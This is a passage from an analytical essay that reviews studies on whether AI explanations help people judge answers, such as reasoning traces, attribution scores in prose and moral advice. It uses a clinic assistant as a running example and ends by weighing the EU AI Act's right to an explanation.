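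share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

With no explanation, for example, recall was 60.9% and precision was 53.3%. At those rates, participants shown 100 right and 100 wrong answers would accept about 114, of which 61 would be right and 53 wrong.

| What participants saw with the answer | Precision | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted (derived) |
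|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% |
| Arguments on both sides | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% |

(The paper also gives the last column directly, with values that differ from these by at most 1.3 percentage points.)

Palod and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised the acceptance of wrong answers, and two-sided arguments lowered it. But reasoning traces raised the acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and hardly changed the acceptance of wrong ones, so they seem to have been informative. They also claim that traces and one-sided arguments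 increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest in the group without explanations, at 47.3%, and was between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups.

The sample is too small to settle much of this. Each figure for wrong answers is based on roughly 100 judgements, so the difference between two conditions has a typical error of about seven points. The gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments is 11 points, and the gap between two-sided arguments and no explanation is only about six. Each person made several judgements, which probably makes the true uncertainty larger.

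The study gives clearer evidence against judging explanations by user satisfaction. Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful in 83.0% of cases and the reasoning traces in 56.5%, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterward and they could not show how R1 reached its answers. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. They judged fewer answers correctly when they found the trace helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

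This design is hard to apply to moral verdicts because many moral dilemmas, unlike science problems, have no correct answer. The clinic could count errors in the parts of a case that do have one, such as whether the patient still has the tablets or whether an alert complied with its written policy. It could not do so for the choice between secrecy and safety if its staff disagree about it.

Arguments on both sides might also work less well in moral cases. When an answer to a physics problem is wrong, the argument for it must contain a mistake, which a reader may notice. In a dilemma, both arguments can be sound, as suggested by the equally high scores for opposite conclusions in *MoReBench*. The nurse might then understand the conflict better but still not know whether to overrule the assistant.

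### Predicting the next verdict

Asking readers to predict a model's verdicts in changed cases, as in the earlier test of stated reasons, avoids the need for a correct moral answer. Researchers call what this measures counterfactual simulatability. The nurse's prediction is right if it matches what the assistant actually does, whether or not the assistant ought to do it. The value of an explanation is

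gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this by asking 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, without an explanation in one phase and with one in the other. The researchers wrote the related questions by making seven kinds of changes to the originals, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

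Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Across the seven types of change, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six. Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent, but that description fits the language models they also used as judges better. Accuracy rose by an average of roughly 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one.

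The participants' written comments help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes they misled people who had been right before. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would also judge police officers' work dangerous.

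The assistant's explanations could fail in the same ways. "I alerted the staff because you have the tablets and said you would take them tonight" gives the nurse a reason she can apply to the next patient. "I alerted the staff because your safety matters" would fit nearly any alert, so it doesn't help her predict when the assistant will send one.

Simulatability can also be a misleading measure, because if the assistant alerts the staff about everyone, the nurse can predict its verdicts perfectly without knowing what produces them. The changed cases therefore have to include some in which the verdict changes.

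### Attribution scores rewritten as prose

LIME and SHAP score each part of a message by its contribution to the output, but few patients could interpret the numbers. Several research groups therefore use a language model to explain the scores in prose. In the earlier example, the patient's threat scored 0.55 and his request for secrecy −0.15. The prose version might read, "Your statement that you would harm yourself made an alert much more likely, and your request for secrecy made it slightly less likely."

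In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. Two language models then rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Some explanations drew on SHAP or LIME scores, while others were based only on the forecast and its inputs. The average ratings for relevance to lay readers were high in every case, at 4.32 with SHAP, 4.31 with LIME and 4.31 with neither. Including the scores improved only the ratings for relevance to experts, and only slightly. By these ratings, an explanation for lay readers is just as good without any evidence of what the forecasting program relied on.

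The same group then tested whether such texts are useful to readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 2,730 judgements, all made by language models standing in for human readers. In four of the experiments, the prose did not significantly improve accuracy. One of these four tested counterfactual simulatability, with the judges predicting how the forecast would move after a change in its inputs. They were right 57.9% of the time with the prose and 53.3% with the scores alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

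One experiment included a placebo, a fluent explanation that belonged to a different week's forecast. Judges estimated the size of the forecast's error with 45.0% accuracy when they had no explanation, 47.9% with the matching explanation and 45.8% with the placebo. Their confidence rose from 3.81 with no explanation to 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with the placebo. The two explanations did not differ significantly in their effect on confidence, so an explanation's content may matter little to how confident people feel, although all these changes are small.

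The last experiment has the most worrying result for a clinic. The researchers corrupted some of the inputs, for example by making consumption in cold weeks implausibly low, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges identified 30% of the corrupted cases as unreliable without the prose, but only 15% with it. With the prose, they also wrongly flagged fewer sound forecasts (1.7%, compared with 5.0%), so it seems to have made them more trusting in general.

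The texts in that experiment accurately described scores that the program had calculated from false inputs. An assistant could likewise misread the patient's message and still explain its verdict accurately, and a well-written explanation might make the nurse less likely to check.

These results need confirmation with people, because the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did both the writing and the judging of the texts. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent text, but their experiments cannot show this.

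### What people do with moral advice

Studies of moral decisions have mostly measured which advice people prefer or follow. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people to choose among three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas. The researchers first used a questionnaire to identify each participant's values, then assigned the advisors' replies based on the answers.

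In one dilemma, the user must choose between going to Maya's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, the first advisor recommends the party because going shows care for Maya. The second also recommends the party, but because going strengthens the user's reputation. The third recommends staying at home, arguing that caring for Maya includes not overextending oneself.

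In 40% of cases, participants chose the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite action. They chose the advisor that matched both their values and their decision in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view based on values they accept. The results don't show a general preference for advisors who share people's reasons, because participants chose the two advisors that agreed with their decision about equally often, even though those advisors differed only in their reasons.

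The preference disappeared when participants considered using the advisors for new tasks. Participants also became more cautious as the AI gained more control. They rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about drafting a message and 38% about letting an advisor act for them. This matters for the clinic because its assistant acts, and a patient who would happily ask it for advice may not have wanted it to send an alert.

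The researchers had the replies written to fit the study's design, so no advisor had reached its recommendation through the reasons it gave. Participants could choose an advisor only by how its reasons sounded. If the clinic picked its assistant this way, it would learn which reasons its patients like to read, but not which assistant acts on those reasons.

Moral advice can also change people's minds, though the reasons it gives may not be the cause. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 younger and older adults about two trolley problems, then showed them ChatGPT's arguments against their answers. More than 30% reversed their judgement in each dilemma. All participants saw counterarguments, so this figure includes anyone who would have changed their answer just from thinking again.

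*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) compared advice given with and without an argument on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced people's judgments in both conditions. A nurse may therefore follow the assistant's verdict whether or not it gives a reason, and if so, her agreement doesn't show that she has examined the reason.

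### Showing people the inside of a model

None of these experiments gave lay readers a probe's output or an attribution graph. The reasoning traces in Palod and colleagues' study came closest, but the model wrote them, so like any stated reasoning, they may not faithfully describe how it reached its answers.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, doubt that showing people a model's internals would help them. Someone has to simplify the internals first, and readers may mistake the resulting concepts for the model's own. The questionable feature labels in the study of moral foundations show how easily this could happen. A nurse who saw a box labelled "care" in a graph could not tell from the graph that an annotator had chosen the word.

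In their view, a system is explainable if people can do something with it, such as change a fact and see a dependable effect. They illustrate this with an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. The clinic adds 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that indicates heart damage), and 0.5 for being over 65. It subtracts 1 if there is clearly another cause. Patients with a total of 2 or more see a cardiologist that day. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. When his blood test shows raised troponin, his score rises to 2.5, and anyone can see why he now qualifies.

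The clinic later adds a chatbot based on a language model. When a physician asks what would happen if the troponin result alone were normal, the chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture, and the physician has nothing to check that answer against.

The example describes well what the staff need, but it makes the chatbot look harder to examine than it is. The physician only asked the chatbot to predict its own behaviour, when she could have changed the troponin result and run the case again. A clinic could add a button to its assistant that reruns an edited message 20 times and reports how often the verdict changes. The nurse could then test the chatbot without learning anything about activations. This would still be less convenient than the points system, because she would have to guess which facts to edit, and an edit's effect could differ between patients.

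### When explanations help

Explanations seem more useful when readers can check them. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people without specialist training to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the system had used to reach each verdict. Some also received an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty, while a control group saw the verdict and a certainty score without an explanation.

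In every condition, participants most often named the documents as the most useful source of information. They consulted the documents less when they had an explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed weak. Participants tended to use the explanations if they trusted the system more and the documents if they trusted it less. Putting the documents in the same window may have made people more likely to use them. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people clicked on links to sources only 22–28% of the time.

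At the clinic, the nearest equivalent to these documents is the patient's own message, with the decisive sentences highlighted. The nurse could then see at once that the assistant had overlooked the word "not". This kind of check works for the factual part of a verdict, but she would still have to decide the moral question of whether danger justifies breaking a confidence.

How much an explanation helps also depends on what the reader already knows. When Palod and colleagues' participants said they could not solve a problem, their accuracy was 46.7% with no explanation, 58.9% with a reasoning trace and 56.7% with arguments on both sides. Those who said they already knew the answer were right 80.0% of the time with no explanation, and no type of explanation improved on that. The subgroups are small, but the pattern suggests that a new member of staff might gain more from the assistant's explanations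 than an experienced nurse, though the new member of staff would also be less able to notice a bad one.

### A right to an explanation under the EU AI Act

A patient in the European Union may be legally entitled to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems. The affected person can ask that organisation (here the clinic, not the system's developer) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

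The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, excluding those for critical infrastructure. EU or national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

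It is unclear whether the clinic's assistant would qualify. Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients, which might cover an assistant that decides whose message needs urgent attention. A general chat assistant that occasionally alerts the staff is harder to classify. If the assistant counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated medical device, it comes under Annex I, and Article 86 does not apply.

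The starting date is also debatable. Most of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU changed the timetable that year through a law known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the obligations for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for those under Annex III and August 2028 for those under Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the exact date for Annex III as 2 December 2027.

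However, *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and that not every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the Omnibus postponed. A clinic could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, and that nobody can use the right to an explanation before 2 December 2027. The literal reading seems slightly stronger, but a court may have to decide.

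The clinic could explain the system's role without any of the methods in the earlier sections, by saying that the assistant read the message and sent an alert, and that a nurse then decided to call the patient. Explaining the main elements of the decision is harder. The explanation includes the nurse's reasons if she made her own judgment. If she simply followed the alert, it has to cover what caused the assistant to send it, and repeating the assistant's stated reasoning could give the patient a false account.

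An ethics module could supply the main elements when its rules settle the case. For an ordinary language model, the most promising candidate is a statement, based on tests, of how changing the message affects the response: "We ran your message again 50 times, and the assistant alerted us 46 times. Without the sentence about the tablets, it alerted us 5 times." The clinic can produce this without access to the model's weights, and the patient can understand and dispute it. Probes, patching and attribution graphs could support such a statement, but their results would have to be put into plain language for him. The Act does not specify how faithful an explanation must be, so a regulator might demand this much or accept less.

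The clinic can make such a statement only if it has kept the full message and its own instructions to the assistant, and still has access to the same version of the model. If the developer has replaced the model by the time the patient asks, new runs will test the replacement, which may give a different verdict for different reasons.
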